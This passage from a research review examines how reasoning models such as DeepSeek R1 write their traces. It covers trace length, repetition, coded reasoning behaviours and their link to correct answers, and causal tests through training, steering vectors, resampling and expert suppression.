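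A second experiment used 48 pairs of sentences, each with a comparative illusion and a control. "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did" sounds acceptable at first but makes no sense, because it compares a number of girls with one person. The control replaces "John" with "boys". Earlier studies found that people read such illusions more slowly than similar ordinary sentences. R1's traces were on average more than 1,000 tokens longer for the illusions than for the controls, with confidence intervals ranging from 775–1,759 to 971–1,817. The human ratings from the earlier research were not public, so Marjanović and colleagues could not compare R1's results with people's on individual items.

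R1 therefore writes more where people struggle, although nobody is known to have trained it to find these sentences difficult. The resemblance is weaker on the control sentences alone. In the second experiment, R1 wrote around 1,000 tokens for most controls and about 3,000 for a smaller group. For one garden-path control, it went back and forth over whether the verb takes an object, while fluent speakers can answer questions about such sentences without discussing grammar. In the second experiment, R1 also sometimes got stuck choosing between answers and repeated exact phrases.

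The researchers also found a higher rate of repeated 5-grams for the confusing sentences than for the controls, though this may be because those traces were longer. They suggest that R1's mathematical training favours explicit, rule-based steps, whereas people understand sentences largely by anticipating what comes next.

The questions may contribute as much to the difficulty as the sentences do. "The memo neared completion while the secretary typed" is easy to read, but it doesn't say whether the secretary was typing the memo, so the reader has to judge. That difficulty is the same in both versions of the sentence, which could explain why trace length correlates with human accuracy just as closely for the controls. In the second experiment, the question "Who graduated from high school last year?" has no single correct answer, and the illusion also makes the reader decide whether to include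 John. R1's longer traces may reflect trouble deciding what to answer as well as trouble reading. Neither explains why R1 repeats the same phrases over thousands of tokens.

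## Which coded patterns go with correct answers

R1's repetition could help it reach right answers, even though it looks wasteful. Several teams have therefore compared traces that end in right answers with those that end in wrong ones. Most studied traces as the models wrote them, so they can show that a pattern accompanies right answers, but not that it causes them.

### Trace length

Marjanović and colleagues had R1 attempt each of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME 50 times, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. For each problem, they sorted the 50 traces into five bins by length and calculated the accuracy in each bin. On multiple problems, accuracy rises with length, reaches a peak and then declines. They call the peak a "sweet spot" and conclude that its position depends on the problem.

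A peak on one problem is weak evidence. With fifty traces split among five bins, each bin averages ten, so one more correct answer raises a bin's accuracy by about ten percentage points. Even if length made no difference, one of the middle three bins would have the highest accuracy about 60% of the time. The average over all 30 problems, with trace lengths rescaled as described earlier, shows the same rise and fall, which is stronger evidence.

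They also tested R1 on multiplication, with 40 pairs of numbers of each size and six attempts at each pair. R1 was always right when the numbers had up to six digits and almost always wrong when they had more than 12, regardless of trace length. For numbers with seven to 11 digits, accuracy again rose as traces got longer and then fell considerably.

Comparisons of trace length need to use attempts at the same problem, because R1 writes longer traces for harder problems and also gets more of them wrong. Suppose it writes 2,000 tokens for an easy problem, which it gets right 90% of the time, and 12,000 tokens for a hard one, which it gets right 10% of the time. After 50 attempts at each, the traces average 3,000 tokens for right answers and 11,000 for wrong ones, even though length had no effect on accuracy in either problem. Comparing attempts at a single AIME problem avoids this, because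 the difficulty is constant. The multiplication test holds only the number of digits constant, so pairs of numbers that need more carrying could still have longer traces and more errors.

Marjanović and colleagues also compared the average trace lengths for right and wrong answers across whole benchmarks. R1's traces were much shorter for right answers on AIME, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and they found a similar difference in Qwen3 and gpt-oss on AIME and MATH-500. They treat this as further support for a sweet spot in trace length, but differences in problem difficulty could produce it even if no trace were too long.

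The comparison within problems is also limited, because an early mistake could make a trace both longer and more likely to end in a wrong answer. Marjanović and colleagues suggest two reasons why very long traces fail. R1 may pursue a wrong approach until it gives up, in which case the length doesn't cause the failure. Or it may find the right answer and then reject it during a check, as in the earlier multiplication example, so that the extra reasoning causes the error. Counting how many of the long, wrong traces contain the right answer as an interim result would help separate these explanations. Some of the longest traces may also have reached the 32,000-token limit before R1 gave an answer.

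The researchers claim that accuracy falls once a trace exceeds the range of lengths that suits the problem. They do not take their results as evidence against letting models reason for longer, because a short trace may not be enough to solve a hard problem.

### Repetition

R1's wrong answers also tend to follow traces with more repeated 5-grams, the measure of rumination described earlier. Marjanović and colleagues call this "some evidence" that rumination is associated with lower accuracy.

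The evidence on repetition is weaker than the evidence on length within a problem. It comes from averages over whole benchmarks, so problem difficulty could again explain the result. Trace length could also explain it, because traces that end in wrong answers are longer, and length alone raises the repetition measure. A better test would take the 50 attempts at one AIME problem and compare the repetition in, say, the first 3,000 tokens of the right and wrong ones.

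### What follows exploration

Li, Fan and colleagues used ThinkARM's labels to study which kinds of sentence, and in which order, go with correct answers. They took 500 traces from R1 and four other open reasoning models and described each trace with about 75 numbers, including its length, the share of its text under each of the eight labels, and how often each label followed each of the others.

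They then fitted a lasso logistic regression, which gives each numeric feature a weight for predicting whether the answer is right and sets the weights of the least useful features to zero. The table shows the main results. The last column converts each weight into the probability of a right answer for a trace that has one standard deviation more of the feature and would otherwise have a 50% chance of being right.

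| Feature | Weight | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explore followed by Monitor | +0.41 | 60% |
| Explore followed by Analyze | +0.31 | 58% |
| Monitor followed by Analyze | +0.28 | 57% |
| Answer followed by Verify | +0.22 | 55% |
| Share of Verify | +0.21 | 55% |
| Implement followed by Read | −0.32 | 42% |
| Total length | −0.36 | 41% |
| Explore followed by Answer | −0.41 | 40% |
| Explore followed by Verify | −0.45 | 39% |
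| Share of Explore | −0.54 | 37% |

Traces with a large share of exploration tend to end in wrong answers, but much depends on what follows the exploration. In Li, Fan and colleagues' account, successful traces pause or return to analysis after a tentative idea, while unsuccessful ones carry on calculating or answer too soon. They interpret a direct move from Explore to Verify as checking an idea before it is developed enough.

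Difficulty could explain much of this as well. On hard problems, a model probably writes "Maybe we can try ..." more often and gets more answers wrong. The regression doesn't control for the problem, though the researchers could have compared right and wrong traces for each one, since the models had all attempted the same 100 problems. They also report no test of how well the weights predict correctness in new traces. About 50 of the 75 numbers kept a weight, which is a lot for 500 traces, and some of the smaller weights may reflect chance.

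The contrast between Monitor and Verify after exploration is especially fragile. In ThinkARM's test set, GPT-5 chose Verify for 12% of the sentences that people had labelled Monitor. "Hmm" and "Is that possible?" could easily express the same doubt about a tentative idea, but the first counts in a trace's favour and the second counts against it. The finding that too much exploration goes with wrong answers depends less on this distinction.

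### Elements in people and models

Li, Kargupta and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from people and models on the 30 everyday problems in their matched study, which left out R1. They conclude that the 28 cognitive elements predict correctness better in people than in models. The table shows average scores, corrected for length, for six of the elements.

| Element | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
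|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Forward chaining | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Selective attention | 1.29 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Logical coherence fits the researchers' conclusion best. People's reasoning tends to be incoherent when their answers are wrong, but models' reasoning is almost as coherent for wrong answers as for right ones. The researchers point out that this makes a model's failures harder to notice from its trace. People also devote more of their reasoning to meta-cognitive controls when they answer incorrectly (25%) than when they answer correctly (17%), and most of the increase is in self-awareness.

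For checking, however, the table shows the opposite. Verification, evaluation and backtracking differ more between right and wrong answers in models than in people. The researchers' conclusion rests mainly on the share of reasoning that goes to each of the four groups of elements, which can hide changes within a group. In models' wrong answers, the share for evaluation falls by 44%, but the total for meta-cognitive controls doesn't change significantly because other controls in the group offset the drop.

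Sample size may also contribute. The published averages imply only about 95 wrong answers from models, compared with more than 800 from people, so a difference of the same size is harder to detect in models.

It is also unclear whether checking helps the models. In the earlier comparison, they checked far less on case analyses than on story problems, while people's checking changed little. If models also get more case analyses wrong, checking will correlate with correct answers even if it never corrects an error. Comparing right and wrong answers within each type of problem would remove the effect of problem type.

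Li, Kargupta and colleagues did make such a comparison in their larger collection of traces, which includes R1. They used pointwise mutual information:

association = log(success rate of traces with the element / success rate of all traces)

With negative values set to zero, the average association over all elements was 0.091 for well-structured problems, 0.298 for intermediate ones and 0.217 for ill-structured ones. If the logarithms are natural, a success rate of 60% for all traces would rise to about 75% for traces containing an element with an association of 0.217, and to about 66% for one with an association of 0.091.

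The researchers suggest that choosing the right kind of reasoning matters more when a problem has no set procedure. Success on a routine calculation may depend on carrying out each step accurately, and the presence of an element doesn't measure that accuracy.

### Checks during a solution and checks of the answer

Local verifications outnumber global ones by about 19 to 6 in the traces that *ReasoningFlow* covers, so most checking happens while a solution is still in progress. The four-stage taxonomy, by contrast, emphasizes what R1 does after its first answer.

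*ReasoningFlow* tested whether local checks help by examining those that led to an explicit correction, marked by an "attack" edge. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each step was logically correct, using the earlier steps it depends on. It rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of their replacements as correct. The replacements also contributed to a correct final answer more often, in 20% of cases versus 5% for the originals.

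These corrections improve the reasoning on average, but at most 36% of them can have repaired an error, because only 36% of the original steps were wrong. In the other cases, the model replaced a step that was already sound, or one that followed logically from a misreading. The difference between 20% and 5% is also partly to be expected, since a model that has just replaced a step will usually continue from the new one.

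Global checks appear to help less. According to *ReasoningFlow*, two 2025 studies, by Zhao and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues, found that most of these checks end by restating the original answer, whether or not it was right. A good check should confirm a right answer, but one that restates a wrong answer has failed, and if this happens regularly, the later cycles add length without improving accuracy.

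The taxonomy codes the re-checks in the robe problem as reconstruction, but it codes a correction made halfway through a first solution as part of the bloom cycle. A count of reconstruction cycles therefore mostly captures the checks least likely to change anything and misses many that do, which can make R1's reasoning look more like wasteful rumination than it is.

The contrast between the two kinds of check may be smaller than it looks, though, because *ReasoningFlow*'s results on local checks cover only those that led to a correction, while the finding about global checks covers all of them. Many local checks may just confirm what the model has written. A fair comparison would need the share of each kind that corrects an error and the share that replaces something right with something wrong. ThinkARM's results give a small positive weight to Verify sentences that follow an Answer sentence,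 so they don't suggest that checking an answer is useless.

*ReasoningFlow* also offers some evidence that R1's comments on its own steps indicate whether they are correct. Steps that a model comments on positively are correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps it expresses uncertainty about and 45.6% for those it comments on negatively. Gemini judged each step using only what came before it, so the later comment could not influence the verdict. Marjanović and colleagues may still be right that R1's expressions of confidence are a poor guide to when it will stop.

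### Wrong steps that don't matter

A trace can contain many errors and still end in a correct answer. Across the three reasoning models in *ReasoningFlow*, 79.6% of wrong steps did not contribute to any answer, usually because the model abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6.0% contributed to a correct answer, and 14.4% to a wrong one.

The first figure is probably too high because the annotator model misses some edges. A missing edge can disconnect an error from the answer that depends on it, although graphs often have several routes between two steps.

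Still, the result helps explain why the number of errors in a trace is a poor predictor of whether its answer is correct. A model that tries five approaches and abandons four will make more mistakes than one that tries a single approach, but mistakes in the abandoned attempts need not affect the answer.

### Correct code

Programming offers a cleaner test of correctness because a computer can run the finished code. Huang and colleagues used this test on 866 Python tasks, running Qwen3-32B five times with reasoning on and five times with it off.

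| Benchmark | Task | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | Write two related functions | 71.1% | 76.5% |
| MBPP Pro | Write two related functions | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| BugsInPy | Fix a bug in a real project | 3.5% | 7.9% |

The gain was statistically significant in four of the five runs on BugsInPy, two of the five on HumanEval Pro, and none on MBPP Pro. The model still wrote a median of more than 2,000 tokens of reasoning per task on MBPP Pro. In relative terms, reasoning helped most with the real bugs in BugsInPy, where it more than doubled a very low success rate.

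Longer traces did not reliably go with better code across models either. The four reasoning models in the study, two of them distilled from R1, all scored between 76.0% and 77.1% on HumanEval Pro. On MBPP Pro, two of the four did worse than Qwen3 with reasoning off. The models differ in other ways too, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of trace length, but they rule out length as a simple measure of quality.

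Yin and colleagues looked for patterns within programming traces, comparing valid with invalid reasoning rather than correct with incorrect code. They defined a valid trace as one that is consistent and progresses coherently towards a solution. Three language models judged each trace three times, and two people decided the cases where the combined verdict was not confident enough. For the updated R1, this gave 1,439 valid traces and 251 invalid ones.

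Valid traces averaged 3,690 tokens and invalid ones 6,609. Checking, writing code and supporting remarks made up 41% of the actions in valid traces and 24% in invalid ones. Design, reflection and recalling knowledge made up 25% of the actions in valid traces and 39% in invalid ones.

Valid and invalid traces also differed in the order of actions. In debugging, 21.7% of R1's valid traces went from writing code to checking it and then to a closing remark, compared with 4.0% of invalid ones. R1 went from checking back to design and then to reflection in 20.0% of invalid traces and 2.7% of valid ones. When writing code, the distilled model alternated between recalling knowledge and redesigning the solution in 56.4% of its invalid traces and 15.9% of its valid ones.

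Yin and colleagues conclude that revisiting earlier work is productive when the model returns to a check and unproductive when it keeps reopening the design. This conclusion follows partly from their method, because they told the judges to look for coherent progress, and a trace that keeps redesigning its solution is likely to fail that standard regardless of the program it produces. Longer traces are also more likely to contain any given coded sequence.

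The judges considered 85% of the updated R1's traces valid, but in the team's separate runs its answers passed the tests on only about 70% of the tasks. If the pass rate was similar for the judged traces, at least one trace in seven was judged valid but led to a wrong answer. The team had test results for all four programming tasks, so it could have compared the coded patterns in traces that led to passing answers with those in traces that led to failing ones.

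## Interventions and internal measurements that test the categories

Problem difficulty could explain many of the correlations between coded patterns and correct answers, so researchers have also tested the patterns' effects by changing them through the model's training data, activations, prompt and trace text. These experiments also help determine whether a label such as "backtracking" identifies a process inside the model or only describes its prose.

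### Training on the four behaviours

In the Countdown experiment described earlier, Qwen-2.5-3B showed more verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining than Llama-3.2-3B, and it gained more from reinforcement learning. To test whether these behaviours caused the larger gain, Gandhi and colleagues "primed" the models by training them on example solutions before reinforcement learning.

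Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples. One dataset showed all four behaviours, one showed only backtracking, and three paired backtracking with one other behaviour. Two control datasets had no reasoning. One left the reasoning space empty, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to match the length of the four-behaviour examples.

Qwen and Llama both improved substantially after priming with backtracking, and Llama matched or exceeded the roughly 60% that Qwen had reached. After priming with either control, Llama solved only 30 to 35% of the games, about the same as with no priming, so extra length alone did not help.

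Another dataset showed all four behaviours in solutions that ended in wrong answers, and it worked as well as the dataset with correct solutions. A solution can be a good example of checking and backtracking even if its answer is wrong. Reinforcement learning can then favour the attempts that succeed.

The evidence is strongest for backtracking, which was in every dataset that helped. No dataset contained verification without backtracking. When Llama had learned all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened backward chaining and subgoal setting. Those last two survived if backtracking was the only other behaviour in the examples.

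The placeholder control removes the calculations along with the behaviours, so it does not separate their effects. A closer comparison would use worked solutions of the same length with no checks or changes of approach. Gandhi and colleagues got a similar result with more natural text when they continued Llama's pretraining on web pages about mathematics, filtered to emphasise the behaviours. Llama then improved as Qwen had.

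These were small models playing one game, but the result fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning amplified habits R1-Zero's base model already had.

### Steering distilled models

A steering vector is a list of numbers that represents how a model's activations differ, on average, between text with a certain feature and text in general. Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes should produce more of the feature, and subtracting it should produce less.

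Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, examined 100 traces from R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o. They settled on six categories: initialization (restating the task), deduction, adding knowledge, testing examples, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. They then had R1-distilled models attempt 500 tasks and used GPT-4o to label the text. For each category they calculated:

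steering vector = mean activations in passages with the label − mean activations in all the text

The researchers included the token just before each passage, where the model may already be shifting to the new behaviour. They applied the vectors in the middle layers, where the vectors strongly affected the model's predictions, and avoided early layers, where activations mostly represent particular words.

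They tested the vectors on 50 new tasks with three distilled models of 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Adding the backtracking vector increased the share of text that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that share. The vectors for uncertainty and testing examples worked the same way. They did not steer initialization or deduction, which ordinary models show about as often as reasoning models do.

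The distilled models' activations therefore contain directions that control how much text of these kinds the models write. However, GPT-4o labelled the text used both to build and to evaluate the vectors. A vector that only made the model write "Wait" more often could have passed the test if GPT-4o tended to label such sentences as backtracking. The experiment also measured the amount of labelled text, not accuracy, and capped every response at 1,000 tokens. R1's traces for competition problems are many times longer, so the results don't show how steering would affect a long series of re-checks.

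### Steering base models

In October 2025, Venhoff and much the same team published a more ambitious experiment, which they later revised. They tried to make base models, which have had no reasoning training, solve problems by steering them at the right moments. For each category that their sparse autoencoder had found in the activations of reasoning models, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the token the reasoning model would write next.

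The combined system works one token at a time:

1. The base model and the reasoning model both predict the next token from the same text.
2. If they agree, the system writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activations to choose a category.
4. The system adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

The researchers measured success by how much of the difference in accuracy between the two models the system made up:

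gap recovered = (combined system − base model) / (reasoning model − base model)

The table shows the revised results on MATH-500 for three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Reasoning training | Base model | Combined system | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
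| QwQ-32B | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Supervised, on R1's data | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the system recovered an average of 76% of the gap for four models trained only by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for distilled models, but their published results match that figure only if QwQ-32B is included. The four R1-distilled models alone average about 8%, and for the two smallest, the system did worse than the base model on two of the three benchmarks.

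Further tests on two of the Open-Reasoner-Zero models show that the choice of category matters. Choosing categories at random reduced the recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the system less accurate than the base model. The categories evidently distinguish situations in which the base model benefits from different kinds of help. But the tests evaluated the categories only as a set, and another way of grouping the same situations might also have worked.

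Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning its base model already has, whereas distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that recovery may instead have been low for distilled models because their method failed to find good vectors. Either way, the 15 categories from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B listed earlier have much weaker causal support than the categories from Open-Reasoner-Zero. The experiment did not include R1 or R1-Zero.

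### Rewriting traces

Chen and colleagues used LOT to find differences between Qwen3-32B and smaller models in the same family on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Redundant re-evaluation and inconsistent use of scientific principles in the smallest model's traces were associated with wrong answers, while checking that a method applied to the problem was associated with correct ones.

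Researchers wanted to know whether changing these habits would change the answers. The simplest approach would be to put instructions in the prompt, but they found that reasoning models often ignore instructions about the content of their traces. When they told open models to begin a trace with the sentence "I am a large language model", none did so reliably. The Qwen3 models often put the sentence in the final answer instead.

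The researchers therefore had each small model rewrite its own trace. The model summarised the trace as a list of steps, added or removed steps according to the patterns found earlier, expanded the list into a new trace, and answered the question from that trace. For comparison, the models also expanded unedited summaries.

The rewriting raised accuracy by 3.3 to 5.7% for the models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Summarising lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy so much that it finished below its original score, even though editing the summary recovered some of the loss.

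These results show that the content of a trace can affect the answer, but they do not isolate the effect of any one category, because the edits changed several habits at once. A model that adds a step to check whether a formula applies must also reason further about the formula, and that reasoning may help more than the change of style. Comparing this step with an added step of similar length but a different kind would help separate the two effects.

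### Guidance in the prompt

Li, Kargupta and colleagues did use prompts. For each type of problem, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the sequence of cognitive elements most associated with success into written guidance. For a dilemma, the guidance tells the model to identify the competing positions, think of ways to resolve the conflict, and then work out the consequences of each.

The experiment tested 15 models on 11 types of problem, with 50 problems of each type. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for models grouped by their original accuracy.

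| Models | All problems | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five strongest | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Five weakest | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. In the weakest group, Olmo-3-7B gained 6.7 points and DeepScaleR-1.5B lost 13.1. Among the R1-distilled models, the change ranged from a loss of 9.5 points for the smallest to a gain of 6.5 for the largest.

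The large gain on dilemmas is hard to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the reference answers for problems without a checkable solution. GPT-4.1 judged the models' responses against these references, so the guidance may have raised scores partly by making responses more like Claude's. This doesn't affect problems with known answers, where the gains were smaller.

The main comparison was between guidance and no guidance, so it can't show whether the benefit came from the particular sequence or from sensible general advice. Comparing the guidance with a version that has the same elements in a different order would test the sequence better. It would also help to know how closely the models followed the guidance, since Chen and colleagues had trouble getting models to follow similar instructions.

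### Which sentences change the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of individual sentences instead of adding or removing a whole category. They chose ten MATH problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25 and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories similar to ThinkARM's.

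The first method was to interrupt the trace after each sentence and force the model to answer. By this measure, calculations mattered most. But a calculation may be almost inevitable once the model has chosen a plan, in which case much of the calculation's importance is due to the plan.

The second method takes this into account. The researchers generated 100 continuations that include the sentence and 100 that start just before it. From the second set, they kept only continuations whose next sentence had a clearly different meaning. They then compared the final answers:

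importance = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the probability of each answer without the sentence, and q is its probability with the sentence. Suppose that without the sentence, the model would answer 19 in 30% of cases and 20 in the rest. Using natural logarithms, a sentence that raises the share of 19s to 80% has an importance of 0.58, and one that raises it to 32% has an importance of about 0.001.

By this measure, the most important sentences made plans or dealt with uncertainty, a category that includes backtracking. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less.

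One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. As it continues this way, its chance of reaching the right answer falls. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The first method, which forces the model to answer partway through, does not detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model has not yet done the conversion at that point.

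The evidence comes from only 20 traces, and the researchers left out everything after the point in each trace at which more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Most rumination would fall in the part they left out, so the finding that backtracking matters does not extend to every "Wait" in a long trace.

Bogdan and colleagues also studied the model's attention heads, the components through which it draws on earlier tokens. Some heads focused on a few earlier sentences, mostly about plans, uncertainty or checking. Disabling those heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads.

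However, the two kinds of evidence agree only loosely, with a correlation of 0.22 between the attention a sentence received from these heads and its effect on later sentences. The researchers acknowledge that a sentence's position in the trace also influences how much attention it gets.

### Links in the text and links in the model

Bogdan and colleagues' third method estimates how much one sentence depends on an earlier one. It blocks all attention to the earlier sentence and measures how much the model's predictions for the later one change. In principle, this could show whether the links a reader sees in a trace correspond to links in the model's computation.

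*ReasoningFlow* makes this comparison for QwQ-32B's traces on AIME problems, using the blocking scores to predict which steps have an edge between them in its graphs. The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than assuming that each step depends on the few steps just before it. Nearby steps tend to be linked in the text and also to influence each other in the model, which could account for most of the match.

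The team concludes that the causal links do not reflect the structure of the text. The mismatch does not prove that the model fails to use the premises it cites, because an imperfect measurement could also produce it. If a model has stated a result three times, blocking one statement leaves the other two available, so the score may be low even though the model depends on the result. Blocking attention also creates a situation that did not occur in training. The annotator model's errors in labelling edges could also contribute.

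### Planning, checking and the choice of experts

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) tested whether a router's choices depend on the kind of step the model is writing. Most of their measurements come from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, and none come from R1.

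GPT-5.5 labelled each sentence or clause as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a single token's label from the router's scores in one layer. Its average F1 was 0.61, compared with 0.10 for always guessing the most common label.

The classifier detected more than words such as "wait". On whole segments, router scores gave an F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.57 for a classifier based on word frequencies. The score fell only to 0.68 when the researchers ignored the first five tokens of each segment, where such words usually appear. Experts associated with a label on one dataset also tended to be associated with it on others, from mathematics to common-sense questions. The labels therefore reflect some difference inside the model beyond vocabulary, although Wang and colleagues did not check how well GPT-5.5 agrees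 with people.

A label that can be read from the router may not describe what the experts do. Wang and colleagues tested this by preventing the router from choosing the experts associated with a behaviour. On 100 problems from MATH-500, suppressing 200 planning experts shortened the model's output by 22%. Suppressing reflection experts lengthened the output by 5%, and it contained fewer expressions of doubt but still included re-checking.

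The researchers explain this by noting that each round of checking begins with a plan, such as "Let me check again." When they suppressed the planning experts, the model still made plans, but its next plan was more often to finish. They rewound one model, Qwen3.6, to 314 points after its first answer and let it continue from each with and without suppression. Suppression raised the number of first plans that wrapped up from 23 to 68 and lowered the number that opened a new line of thought from 23 to 11. The name "planning experts" is therefore misleading if readers take it to mean that the model can't plan without them.

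In wider tests, on four models and four benchmarks, suppressing planning experts also shortened the output by a median of 30%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Suppressing the same number of random experts usually made the output longer. Much of the checking in these traces was evidently unnecessary for the final answer.

### Whether to read traces as thinking

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) call on researchers to stop describing the text a model writes before its answer as reasoning or thinking. They accept that models answer more accurately after writing it, but deny that users can read it as an account of how a model reached its answer.

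They rely partly on Kambhampati's objection, described earlier, that the reward guarantees nothing about individual steps. They also argue that text can resemble a person's rough work without serving the same purpose. In their view, treating the text as thought gives users false confidence in the answer and leads researchers to measure effort by trace length.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the "aha" in DeepSeek's "aha moment" changes only the text from which the model predicts the next token. A person may say "aha" because something has just changed in their mind, but the researchers say a model has no such internal state.

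The word "aha" in a trace doesn't prove that the model had an insight. But the model processes all the preceding text before it writes the word, and its activations at that point may already differ in ways that affect what comes next. The steering experiments, which made models backtrack more or less by using activations from just before and during backtracking, support this possibility. They don't show that the models had anything like a human realisation.

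Gandhi's result with wrong answers supports the sceptics in one respect, because the training examples did not need to contain a valid route to the answer. However, *ReasoningFlow* argues that a model's comments on its own work are more than filler, since steps with positive comments are more often correct. The comments are therefore useful to a reader, whether or not they report anything like a thought.

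The two sides disagree less than the position paper's title suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt research into how the text helps the model from their criticism, citing *Thought Anchors* as an example. A sentence can change the answer without accurately describing the process that led to it. Their criticism applies more directly to terms such as "rumination" and "self-awareness", which suggest a mental process when the coder has observed only a pattern of words.

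### Which categories have causal support

Backtracking has the broadest support. It made a difference in training, and researchers could steer it in R1-distilled models. In *Thought Anchors*, one of the two categories that most affected answers includes backtracking, but it also includes expressions of uncertainty, so the effect cannot be attributed to backtracking alone.

Planning also has good support, from the resampling of an R1-distilled model and from the routing experiments on other models. Expressing uncertainty, testing examples and adding knowledge have narrower support as separate categories, mainly from changes in how often GPT-4o assigned those labels.

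The evidence for verification is weaker than its inclusion in nearly every coding scheme suggests. Gandhi and colleagues never tested it without backtracking, and suppressing reflection experts did not stop models from checking. Backward chaining and subgoal setting have even less support, since Llama did well after reinforcement learning had weakened both.

None of these experiments directly tests the four stages that Marjanović and colleagues describe, or the distinction between re-blooms, rumination and abandonment. Venhoff and colleagues chose not to steer two of their categories, including initialization, the one closest to problem definition.

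Another experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing the stages. They divided Qwen3.6's traces at the first answer, roughly where a bloom cycle would end. Suppressing planning experts only before that point barely changed the trace, and the model reached its first answer after 422 tokens instead of 441. Suppressing them only afterward shortened the output as much as suppressing them throughout.

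The same intervention had very different effects on the two parts of the trace, which gives some support to the boundary between the bloom cycle and the reconstruction cycles. But the model did most of its planning after the first answer, so there was less to suppress before it.

Because R1's weights are open, researchers could test this more directly. They could stop a trace at the start of each reconstruction cycle, generate many continuations with and without that cycle, and compare the final answers. If re-blooms differ from rumination in more than length, removing a re-bloom should change the answer more often than removing an equally long stretch of rumination.
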